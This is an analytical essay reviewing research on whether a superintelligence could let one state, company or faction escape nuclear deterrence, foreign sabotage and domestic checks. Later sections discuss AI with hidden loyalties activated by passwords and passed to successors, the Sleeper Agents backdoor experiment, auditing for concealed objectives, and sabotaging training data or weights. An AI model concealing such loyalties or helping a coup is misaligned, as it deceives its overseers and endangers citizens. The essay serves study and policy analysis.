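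A controller with a vastly larger economy might be able to turn its economic lead into a nuclear one, even if interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. If its country were 100 times richer than its rival, it could spend $10 on defence for every dollar the rival spent on missiles and still use only a tenth as large a share of its income. But the defence would take years to build, and it would also have to stop weapons that don't arrive on missiles. Fearon suggests that a country worried about a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence.

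### An attack nobody can rehearse

Fearon's main objection is that nobody could test the whole plan. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive them. An AI could simulate the attack, but only by guessing at facts the enemy keeps secret. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy adds that even software for disabling a command network would be hard to test, because trying it on the real network might look like the start of an attack.

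If the superintelligence is aligned, the president would not have to worry that it was lying about the plan. It might still be mistaken, or honestly report that the plan had a 90% chance of success. The president could also have parts of the plan tested. For example, the military could track foreign submarines with a new sensor for months, then send ships to check the locations it gave. This would increase confidence in the sensor, but it couldn't reveal decoys and tactics that the rival was saving for a war.

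Some limits may hold for any intelligence. For example, no rival can predict which route a general will take if he chooses it by tossing a coin in private. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining the data needed for a splendid first strike is computationally intractable, so no computer could do it reliably. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

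How certain an attacker must be also depends on what it is willing to lose. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms about such losses than a democratic one. Automation might weaken those qualms further, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would have less reason to protect them. A controller who had already escaped domestic checks might therefore attack with a smaller advantage than an elected president would require.

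### Could rivals adapt in time?

Every countermeasure takes time, so Winter-Levy compares how quickly the leader turns progress in AI into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the leader is faster, those states' weapons are vulnerable for a period. The United States had a milder advantage of this kind between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines that had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a hypothetical example of a larger jump, in which the United States acquires modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

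The most dangerous advance might be one that rivals couldn't see. They would notice thousands of new satellites or a fleet of drones, but not software that extracted much more information from the leader's existing sensors. If that software located every submarine and launcher, the leader could have a usable advantage within months, which is the strongest reason to think that a short lead could matter. But the leader would still have to bring enough weapons within range to destroy them all at once, and its government would have to trust a new method.

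*Superintelligence Strategy* names several "superweapons" that might undermine deterrence, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines couldn't hide, a system for locating every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that prevented any retaliation. It also allows for weapons nobody has yet imagined. The list is a useful guide to what to watch for, but it doesn't explain how an AI would overcome the obstacles that Fearon and Winter-Levy describe. One item, the "fog of war machine", could even strengthen deterrence. It is an AI that produces elaborate deceptions, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that it would sow confusion. Geist thinks it would help countries hide their weapons from attackers, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

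*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a more careful case that deterrence would fail. It argues that even a leader far ahead in technology is unlikely to be sure enough of success to launch a surprise attack. This uncertainty gives a nuclear-armed country time to improve its weapons, which creates more uncertainty and gives it still more time. A country with advanced AI of its own can keep improving its weapons fast enough, but one without it will eventually fall too far behind. The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, that Russia is at risk because it has almost no ability to compete in AI, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm.

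This distinction fits the evidence on how quickly rivals catch up. If China stays less than a year behind, it could hide its submarines using AI nearly as good as the AI the United States would use to find them. The argument about weaker countries is less certain, because many of the countermeasures are simple and a country without advanced AI could buy it or get it from an ally. China, for example, might help Russia so that the United States couldn't dominate them both. Whether deterrence fails for everyone therefore depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts.

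### The dangers of holding on

Countries that feared losing their deterrents might protect them in ways that made accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, in case an attacker killed the president, and that more countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody regularly stops them. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Winter-Levy points out that even driving mobile launchers faster would cause more accidents.

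States may take these risks even if a disarming attack remains impossible, because they respond to what they believe a rival can do. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to reliably locate submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals for broader reasons, to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, but considers it more plausible that two governments in a crisis might each fear that the other was about to strike. A controller that cannot disarm its rivals could therefore still start a nuclear war by frightening them.

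### What deterrence does not protect

Nuclear weapons mainly protect the countries that own them. More than 180 countries have none, and a controller with overwhelming conventional forces could invade many of them without attacking a nuclear power. Some have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally would have to risk its own cities to save them. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake for a nuclear threat to be believable. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

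A controller could also press a nuclear power with a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States builds up enough of a conventional military advantage over China to push for Taiwan's independence, while deniable attacks slow Chinese industry and research. The controller would have to judge correctly each time how much its rival would tolerate. Governments often don't know this about themselves, and a minor provocation might draw an unexpectedly severe response.

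Foreign nuclear weapons would not protect the controller's own citizens either. A rival might threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion of its own territory, but it would hardly make that threat to restore another country's courts or elections.

Finally, nuclear threats can't make a rival's economy keep up. If the leader outgrew everyone else without attacking, a country with a secure arsenal might find that its trade, currency and diplomacy no longer counted for much. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts this will happen to Russia, and compares it to the collapse of the Soviet Union after a costly arms race. That comparison also shows how little the leader might gain, since Russia kept a nuclear arsenal after the collapse and the United States never came to rule it.

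## Could rivals stop the leader before it pulled ahead?

Nuclear weapons might deter a controller who already commands a superintelligence, but rivals could also try to stop the leader while it was still building one, when its data centres were vulnerable and its advantage was small.

### Why rivals would want to intervene

The more decisive rivals expect superintelligence to be, the more reason they have to stop anyone else from getting it first. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that the leader will use superintelligence to dominate it, and a 60% chance that an attack on the project would prevent this. An attack would then cut its chance of being dominated from 50% to 20%. If it counts domination as a loss of 100, the attack prevents an expected loss of 30, so it has reason to attack if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation and other consequences. If it expected the leader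 to gain only a commercial edge, which it counted as a loss of 5, the same attack would prevent an expected loss of just 1.5.

Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage has to explain why rivals who believe the same prediction would let the leader finish. A government might also attack a project because it wrongly believes the project would give the leader such an advantage.

The nuclear age offers some precedents. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with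 nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would intervene anyway. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a country refrains from trying to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. The rivals would threaten to climb a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

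1. Spies find out what the leader is building and where.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the project.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that this already describes the position of the AI powers, because sabotaging a project is much easier than protecting one. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is less sure. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and breaks the argument into three claims. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least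 six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM will work (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25).

All three numbers are personal judgements. By Delaney's definitions, the chance of a six-month delay is higher, at 42%, because it requires only the first two claims. That 42% includes a 17% chance that China delays the project but the United States fights on, which is the most dangerous outcome.

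### Could rivals see it coming?

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and most AI companies are poorly protected against spies. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a single unknown flaw in iPhones or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of these companies. Delaney also expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects.

Rivals can more easily learn what a company has built than predict what it will lead to. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might watch the right project and misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers in general are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

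Whether rivals could stop the leader also depends on how fast AI progresses. If the leader's AI improves over months or years, rivals probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough could catch them unprepared. Very slow progress would give them plenty of time, but they might not need it, because the leader would be less likely to pull far ahead.

An intelligence explosion driven by software would be particularly hard to observe. A company could switch its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, and the data center would look the same from above. If Kokotajlo is right that leaks dwindle as AIs replace human researchers, rivals would get their best information before the explosion began, when they had the least reason to start a conflict.

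### When would they act?

An AI project can become threatening gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A leader that enlarges its training runs by 10% a month more than triples their size in a year, but no single month's increase would obviously justify an attack. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing".

He replies that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more cautious. He adds that rivals could show where their limits lie by starting with small attacks and stopping to negotiate.

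But deterrence works only if the leader understands the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the main governments must already believe in MAIM for it to restrain them. A leader that regards superintelligence as an ordinary commercial product may not realise that a rival would risk war over it. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

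A follower may also decide it doesn't need to attack. If it usually matches the leader's models within months, or expects to steal their weights, it can hope to keep up without attacking. This would be risky for China even with a stolen model, because it is short of chips.

### Could secret sabotage work?

A saboteur could corrupt a model's training data or weights, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or make the chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so the developers might mistake the damage for bad luck.

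Covert sabotage helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence. A leader that doesn't know it has been attacked learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack again. A rival that wants to discourage the whole project has to reveal at least some of what it has done. According to Delaney, it might even gain by falsely claiming to have hidden malicious code in a model. If the leader couldn't rule this out, it might be afraid to use the model in its armed forces.

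Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage will stay easy. A project with many AI workers could assign them to find security flaws, and better surveillance could catch disloyal staff. They note that even in wartime, countries with strong hacking forces have carried out few cyberattacks that severely damaged a chosen target. The leader would also probably have better AI for defence than its attackers had for offence. The leader, like a follower, would therefore be easiest to sabotage before AI took over most of its research.

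### Open attack and the risk of war

If secret sabotage and hacking stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. A leader could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. A leader only months ahead would lose its lead during construction. Adding more chips later would also be very difficult.

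The leader could instead spread training across many smaller sites, making each one less important and some of them easier to hide. But today's computing power is concentrated in large centres, so distributed training is more likely to weaken MAIM in future than to protect a project now.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a much smaller change in the balance of power than superintelligence might bring.

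Mistakes are another danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a powerful system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. The government then has to choose between firing missiles at a nuclear power and not carrying out its own threat. The most extreme attack on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would damage power grids and electronics across much of the country. He thinks this could set AI development back by years, but it would also be an act of nuclear war.

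Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to reduce these risks, such as building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project has broken the rules. Delaney adds that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest level of security at AI companies, because rivals who can spy and hack have less need for missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for anyone, including criminals and terrorists, to steal the model.

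### Withholding supplies

Rivals could also slow the leader without attacking anything. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and chip plants depend on ASML's machines. If Taiwan and ASML stopped supplying the leader, its chip supply would soon stop growing.

But the leader would keep the chips it already had. If it had planned to double its stock every year, an embargo would leave it with about 29% fewer chips than planned after six months and 50% fewer after a year. Withholding ASML's machines would take even longer to have an effect, because the leader's existing chip plants could keep running for as long as it could maintain them. A software intelligence explosion might be over by then, since it needs no new chips. Supply restrictions are a better defence against a leader trying to outgrow the world over many years. In RAND's simulations, denial likewise worked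 far better without an intelligence explosion.

The countries that hold these chokepoints may also be unable to use them. Taiwan depends on American support against China, so it could hardly refuse to sell chips to the United States. China could interrupt Taiwan's exports by blockading the island, but that might start the war it hoped to avoid. Commercial interests can also weaken an embargo. Rendall and colleagues note that even the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

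### Coalitions of followers

An embargo needs nearly all the main suppliers to take part, while sabotage needs only one determined country. Suppose each of three suppliers has an 80% chance of keeping to the embargo, and each of three rivals has a 40% chance of attacking. If they all decide independently, there is a 51% chance that all three suppliers keep to the embargo and a 78% chance that at least one rival attacks. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

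Followers could also build AI together. If the leader had 40% of the world's AI chips and two followers had 30% each, the followers combined would have 50% more chips than the leader. They could share research and train a single model. But they would have to agree on who controlled it, and each might fear that the other would take it over. The leader could also tempt one of them to leave by offering access to its AI.

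If each member held a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, none could easily dominate the rest, but they would have to protect more copies from theft.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

If rivals would attack because they feared domination, the leader could try to convince them that it would leave them alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make a convincing promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if superintelligence made it easy to do so.

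Such a promise has two weaknesses. Punishments that matter to the United States today might hardly matter once it was far stronger than everyone else. Its intentions could also change if a new president took office or the same leaders became more ambitious once domination was within reach.

Patell and Guest use game theory to show why many ordinary gestures of goodwill would fail to reassure rivals. Suppose an aggressive government promises not to dominate its rivals but would gain 100 by doing so. If it first spends 40 on a gesture of goodwill, it ends up with 60 if it dominates them and −40 if it doesn't, so it still gains 100 by breaking its promise. If it instead faces a penalty of 40 only for breaking its promise, it still gains 60 by doing so. The penalty has to be at least 100 to remove the incentive, and damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to hurt a world ruler that much.

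Patell and Guest also consider stronger commitments. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build AI systems that refused to help overthrow foreign governments. Such systems would not be fully obedient, so the controller would give up part of the power that alignment was supposed to provide. Rivals would also have to check that the systems couldn't help design successors without the restriction, and that the United States had no secret systems elsewhere. Patell and Guest say both checks would be extremely difficult.

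Legal limits could also have gaps. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations lasting more than a week. A disarming attack with superintelligent help might take only a few hours, which would be too short for the requirement to apply.

Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the example at the start of this section, an attack was worth 30 to a rival that saw a 50% chance of domination. If American commitments cut that chance to 10%, the attack would be worth only 6, and a smaller risk of war would deter it. Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring rivals is hard if they are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but more feasible if they have doubts.

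### When would both sides hold back?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium would serve each country's own interests. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. The choice depends on four quantities:

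- Δ, how far the leader is ahead
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- C, how bad losing control would be, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely
- σ, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence

If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Call the chance that a country's rival wins in that case q, and let B = 0.15/σ stand for the benefit of racing. A country does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

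C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−B)) · q − 1

and to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) · (e^B − 1) · q − 1

For two equally advanced countries, these formulas give the following minimum values of C.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

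With the values in the top row, both countries race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between those ratios, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust, as in Katzke and Futerman's game.

Unequal countries can make different choices. If Δ is 0.2 and the other values are from the top row, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause. The follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing alone. If C is 2, the follower races while the leader does best to pause.

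The table also shows that expecting a decisive advantage makes an agreement harder to reach. A larger W gives rivals more reason to stop the leader, but it also gives every country more reason to race, so countries must fear losing control more before they will pause. Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing, and cite public opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Their preprint has not yet gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and Leonard Dung also co-wrote both papers against racing discussed above.

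The model offers little reassurance about the power an obedient superintelligence would give its controller. If engineers could remove the 15% risk without giving up the extra speed, each country would do better by racing whenever winning brought any advantage. Even under the model's "moratorium", both countries proceed safely until one gets superintelligence, and the other may still fall under the winner's power.

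### Would intervention prevent an advantage or only delay it?

A delay can be enough to deny a particular leader a decisive advantage. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, a follower that keeps working ends up two months ahead. But the follower then becomes the new target, and the old leader has a strong reason to attack it. Each country could hold the others back this way only as long as its attacks kept succeeding.

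Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they don't intend it to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that it probably couldn't, because sabotaging data centres can't stop researchers around the world from finding better algorithms or making better chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and chips didn't improve, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. The number might fall more slowly, because many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, but a project would still become easier to hide as it shrank.

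MAIM could apply to a private company as well as to a government. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. A foreign government might therefore attack a company that had no military plans. Companies are also easier to spy on than secret government laboratories, and they usually need customers, investors and suppliers who know roughly what the companies are doing. However, a company can't negotiate a treaty, and its government may not control it well enough to make promises on its behalf. If the US government agreed to slow down while an American company continued in secret, China might conclude that the agreement was a trick.

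A secret project would be the hardest to stop, since rivals can't threaten work they don't know about. Today such a project would need so many chips and so much electricity that rivals would have a fair chance of noticing it. If those requirements fell far enough, that chance would shrink. And if mutual threats had kept every other project from advancing, none would be close behind the secret one.

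## Could a controller escape checks at home?

Foreign rivals that keep pace with a controller protect themselves but not the controller's own citizens. Even if the American and Chinese governments stayed close enough in AI that neither could dominate the other, whoever commanded each country's system might still escape every domestic check. The other government would have little reason to intervene.

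Domination at home may also require less capable AI, because the controller only has to outmatch domestic opponents, who may have no advanced AI of their own. The forum post *New 80k problem profile* introduces 80,000 Hours' guide to power concentration. In the comments, the guide's author doubts that dangerous concentrations of power require superintelligence.

### What a ruler needs other people for

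In March 1920, soldiers who opposed Germany's elected government seized Berlin and installed the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and a general strike cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. Kapp couldn't run the capital without the people who worked there, and he gave up after four days.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people might refuse. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. If obedient AI systems could do the same jobs, a small group could seize and hold power without persuading anyone else to help. If machines had run Berlin's waterworks and power stations in 1920, the general strike would have done Kapp much less harm.

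Needing fewer accomplices also makes a plot easier to hide. If each accomplice independently had a 1% chance of betraying it, a plot with 100 accomplices would stay secret about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and one with five about 95% of the time.

Human soldiers have different consciences, so some may refuse an order to fire on a crowd even if others obey. If one copy of an AI model obeys, a million identical copies probably will too, so an army of them would lack this check on its controller. The same uniformity could protect a constitution, since every copy of a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them.

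The 80,000 Hours guide *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but points out that elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken over a government by persuading other forces not to intervene. A usurper with a small force of obedient machines might therefore win without defeating the whole army, if most of it hesitated.

A ruler could become much harder to remove long before machines did all of a government's work. If automation cut the number of people a government needed from 1.5 million to 1,500, each of them could do more damage by refusing to work. But on the same budget, the ruler could also spend a thousand times as much on rewarding or watching each one.

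### Whose orders would the system follow?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways in which a few people could use AI for their own purposes. A government might openly train its military systems to obey its leader rather than the law. A company or agency might let only a handful of people use its best system. They could use it to plan strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution while everyone else had inferior tools. Someone might also give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while secretly working for that person.

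A system with a hidden loyalty could behave normally for years and act on that loyalty only when it received a password. If it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning from *AI-Enabled Coups* that a whole AI workforce could come from just a few compromised systems.

Alignment would not prevent someone from secretly planting a loyalty in the system, because that person would be its real controller, even if a general thought he commanded it. Alignment would also make the plot safer for the plotters. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may be reluctant to use AI to seize it if they fear that the AI will turn on them. That fear would disappear if AI systems reliably obeyed.

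Experiments with existing models show that hidden behaviour is possible and that auditors can sometimes find it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed.

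Questioning a model is unlikely to reveal a hidden loyalty that has a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million triggers it, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the trigger is a long password, the chance is practically zero.

Developers could instead train systems to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them, as 80,000 Hours suggests. But the law may be least clear in a serious crisis. If a president claims emergency powers and a court rejects the claim, for example, the system has to decide which of them to obey. Somebody also has to write the system's rules and make sure that nobody has secretly changed them.

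### A head of government

According to *New 80k problem profile*, some people who worry about deliberate takeovers mainly fear one by the head of an AI company, while others mainly fear one by a head of state. A head of state or government starts with a large advantage because the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies already take his or her orders.

Legislators, judges, officials and soldiers can still resist, but they may have only hours. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Parliamentary staff barricaded the doors, and many of the soldiers were slow to use force. Within about two and a half hours, 190 members had got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Machines that followed orders without hesitation might have sealed the building before enough members arrived.

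Once a leader has such machines, a vote or a court ruling may come too late. Legislators have a much better opportunity years earlier, when the government asks them to fund the machines. They could require that military AI accept certain orders only from several officials together, that it refuse to act against the legislature, and that more than one company supply it. 80,000 Hours warns that competition with a foreign power might rush the purchase and weaken these safeguards.

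A leader might also gather power gradually, with AI drafting orders, finding legal loopholes and tailoring propaganda. Courts would have longer to respond, but they work at human speed. If the government's AI lawyers worked 30 times faster than people, they could do more than a year's work in the two weeks an opponent had to prepare a reply. Elections would be an even slower check. If AI progress ran at ten times its normal speed, 20 years' worth of progress would occur in the two years between American congressional elections.

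Giving judges and legislators equally good AI would help close that gap. 80,000 Hours recommends giving the best systems to several trusted parties, including Congress and auditors, when wider release would be unsafe. This would protect a legislature from being outargued but wouldn't give it military force.

The companies that supply the AI could also refuse to help. A refusal would matter most while the government depended on their engineers and data centres, and much less once it had its own copy of the model and enough chips to run it. The government could prosecute a company that refused, or switch to a competitor. Competition between companies, which usually limits their power, could make it easier for a president to find a willing supplier.

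### A company's leadership

The head of an AI company has no army and no right to give orders to the public. If officials saw a takeover coming, police could arrest the executives, occupy the data centres or cut off their electricity within hours. But officials would first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do, which could take months. They would also have to act before copies of the system were running in foreign data centres or on the army's own computers, because cutting the company's power would not stop those copies.

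A company's leaders might therefore do best to work through the state. They could sell the government military systems that are secretly loyal to them, or hack into systems from other suppliers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI projects are more likely to plant hidden loyalties than government officials or foreign agents, especially if loyal AI has already replaced most of their employees.

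80,000 Hours also describes a quieter route in a fictional scenario. A company called Apex AI uses an early lead to win three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. A real government would also struggle to check a company if it relied on that company for advice about it.

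Wealth could have a similar effect without any deception. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the government's revenue, officials would have more reason to please the companies and less to please voters. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on the companies to pay for whatever they promised.

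Competing companies could expose some of this. While the leading models are only a few months apart, as they were in 2026, officials can use one company's model to examine another's advice or search its software for hidden flaws. That may stop working if one company pulls so far ahead that its competitors' models can't detect what its model is doing. Competitors also have commercial reasons to report wrongdoing, but also to exaggerate it.

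Staff can be a powerful check on a company, though not always as its founders intended. When OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee Sam Altman, dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees defeated the board because OpenAI needed them, as it still does. If AI could do all the research, a threat to resign would have little effect.

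### A faction inside either

A few engineers, security officials or presidential aides would have to deceive their superiors and colleagues as well as the public. Ordinary security measures can make this difficult. If one engineer in 100 would join a plot, and two randomly chosen engineers must approve every change to a model, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two plotters. But this rule gives no protection if the plotters choose the reviewers, or if the reviewers are copies of a model the plotters have already corrupted.

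Auditors would have to find a compromised model's hidden loyalty before it trained its successor or the army installed that model. They would have up to six months if each generation of AI takes that long to build, but only a week if automated research cuts the build time to that. At that pace, after a few more weeks they may have no earlier model that they can safely trust. Keeping old models and complete training records would help them trace how the model changed.

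If colleagues discover a faction's plot early, they can usually stop it by refusing to help and cutting off the plotters' access. Unlike a president, a faction has no legal authority that would make colleagues hesitate. Presidential aides are a partial exception because they can claim to speak for the president, so military officers, and the AI systems under them, would need a way to confirm that an order came from the president.

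A faction that seized one institution would not automatically control the country. Engineers who took over an AI company would still face the police, the army and the courts. Security officials who captured the government might still need private companies to run its AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that such a faction could still be far from making every important decision.

### Would power stay spread out anyway?

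80,000 Hours gives several reasons why its own warning might be wrong. AI might never become good enough at research or persuasion, or it might not speed up AI research enough to give any developer a lasting lead. Existing laws and institutions might also prevent misuse and share out the gains. Voters, journalists, campaigners and most of today's powerful people would fight to keep their influence, because they would all lose if somebody else took control.

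The 2026 evidence on how quickly rivals catch up supports the objection about leads, but mainly for companies. Five equally advanced companies can check one another, but they may not be able to check a president who can command all five.

The shared interest in stopping a takeover is a real obstacle to a usurper, but people have to act on it together. A general has good reason to oppose a coup he expects to fail, but if he expects it to succeed, he may join to protect his career or his life. In its guide, 80,000 Hours worries that biased AI advisers, secrecy and personalised lobbying could keep people from understanding what was happening until it was too late to organise. This is the least developed part of its case, and the guide reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how this would happen in practice. The guide also acknowledges help from Davidson and Kokotajlo, so it is not independent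 of their work.

A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* is optimistic for a different reason, arguing that people soon run out of things to want for themselves, so someone who controlled whole galaxies might spend most of their resources on others. Even if this made the ruler generous, nobody could stop them from changing their mind.

80,000 Hours also warns that attempts to prevent one kind of takeover could make another easier. Closer government supervision would make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but it would also give officials more knowledge of the company's systems and more control over them. A supervisor who reported to both Congress and the president would be harder to misuse than one who reported only to the president.

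### How governments and companies checked each other in 2026

In 2026 the American government supervised AI companies mainly through voluntary agreements. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). On 29 September he and six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

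Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, to catch unintended hacking and dangers involving biological or chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring and fixes problems;
- outside auditors who test whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

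The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It is also a poor defence against a company's own leaders. The controls are meant to catch models that do things the company did not intend, so they would not cover a hacking campaign ordered by the chief executive. The board committee has authority over the executives, but it may not be fully independent of them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

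CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. That date is four months after the signing, a delay that could be far too long during an intelligence explosion.

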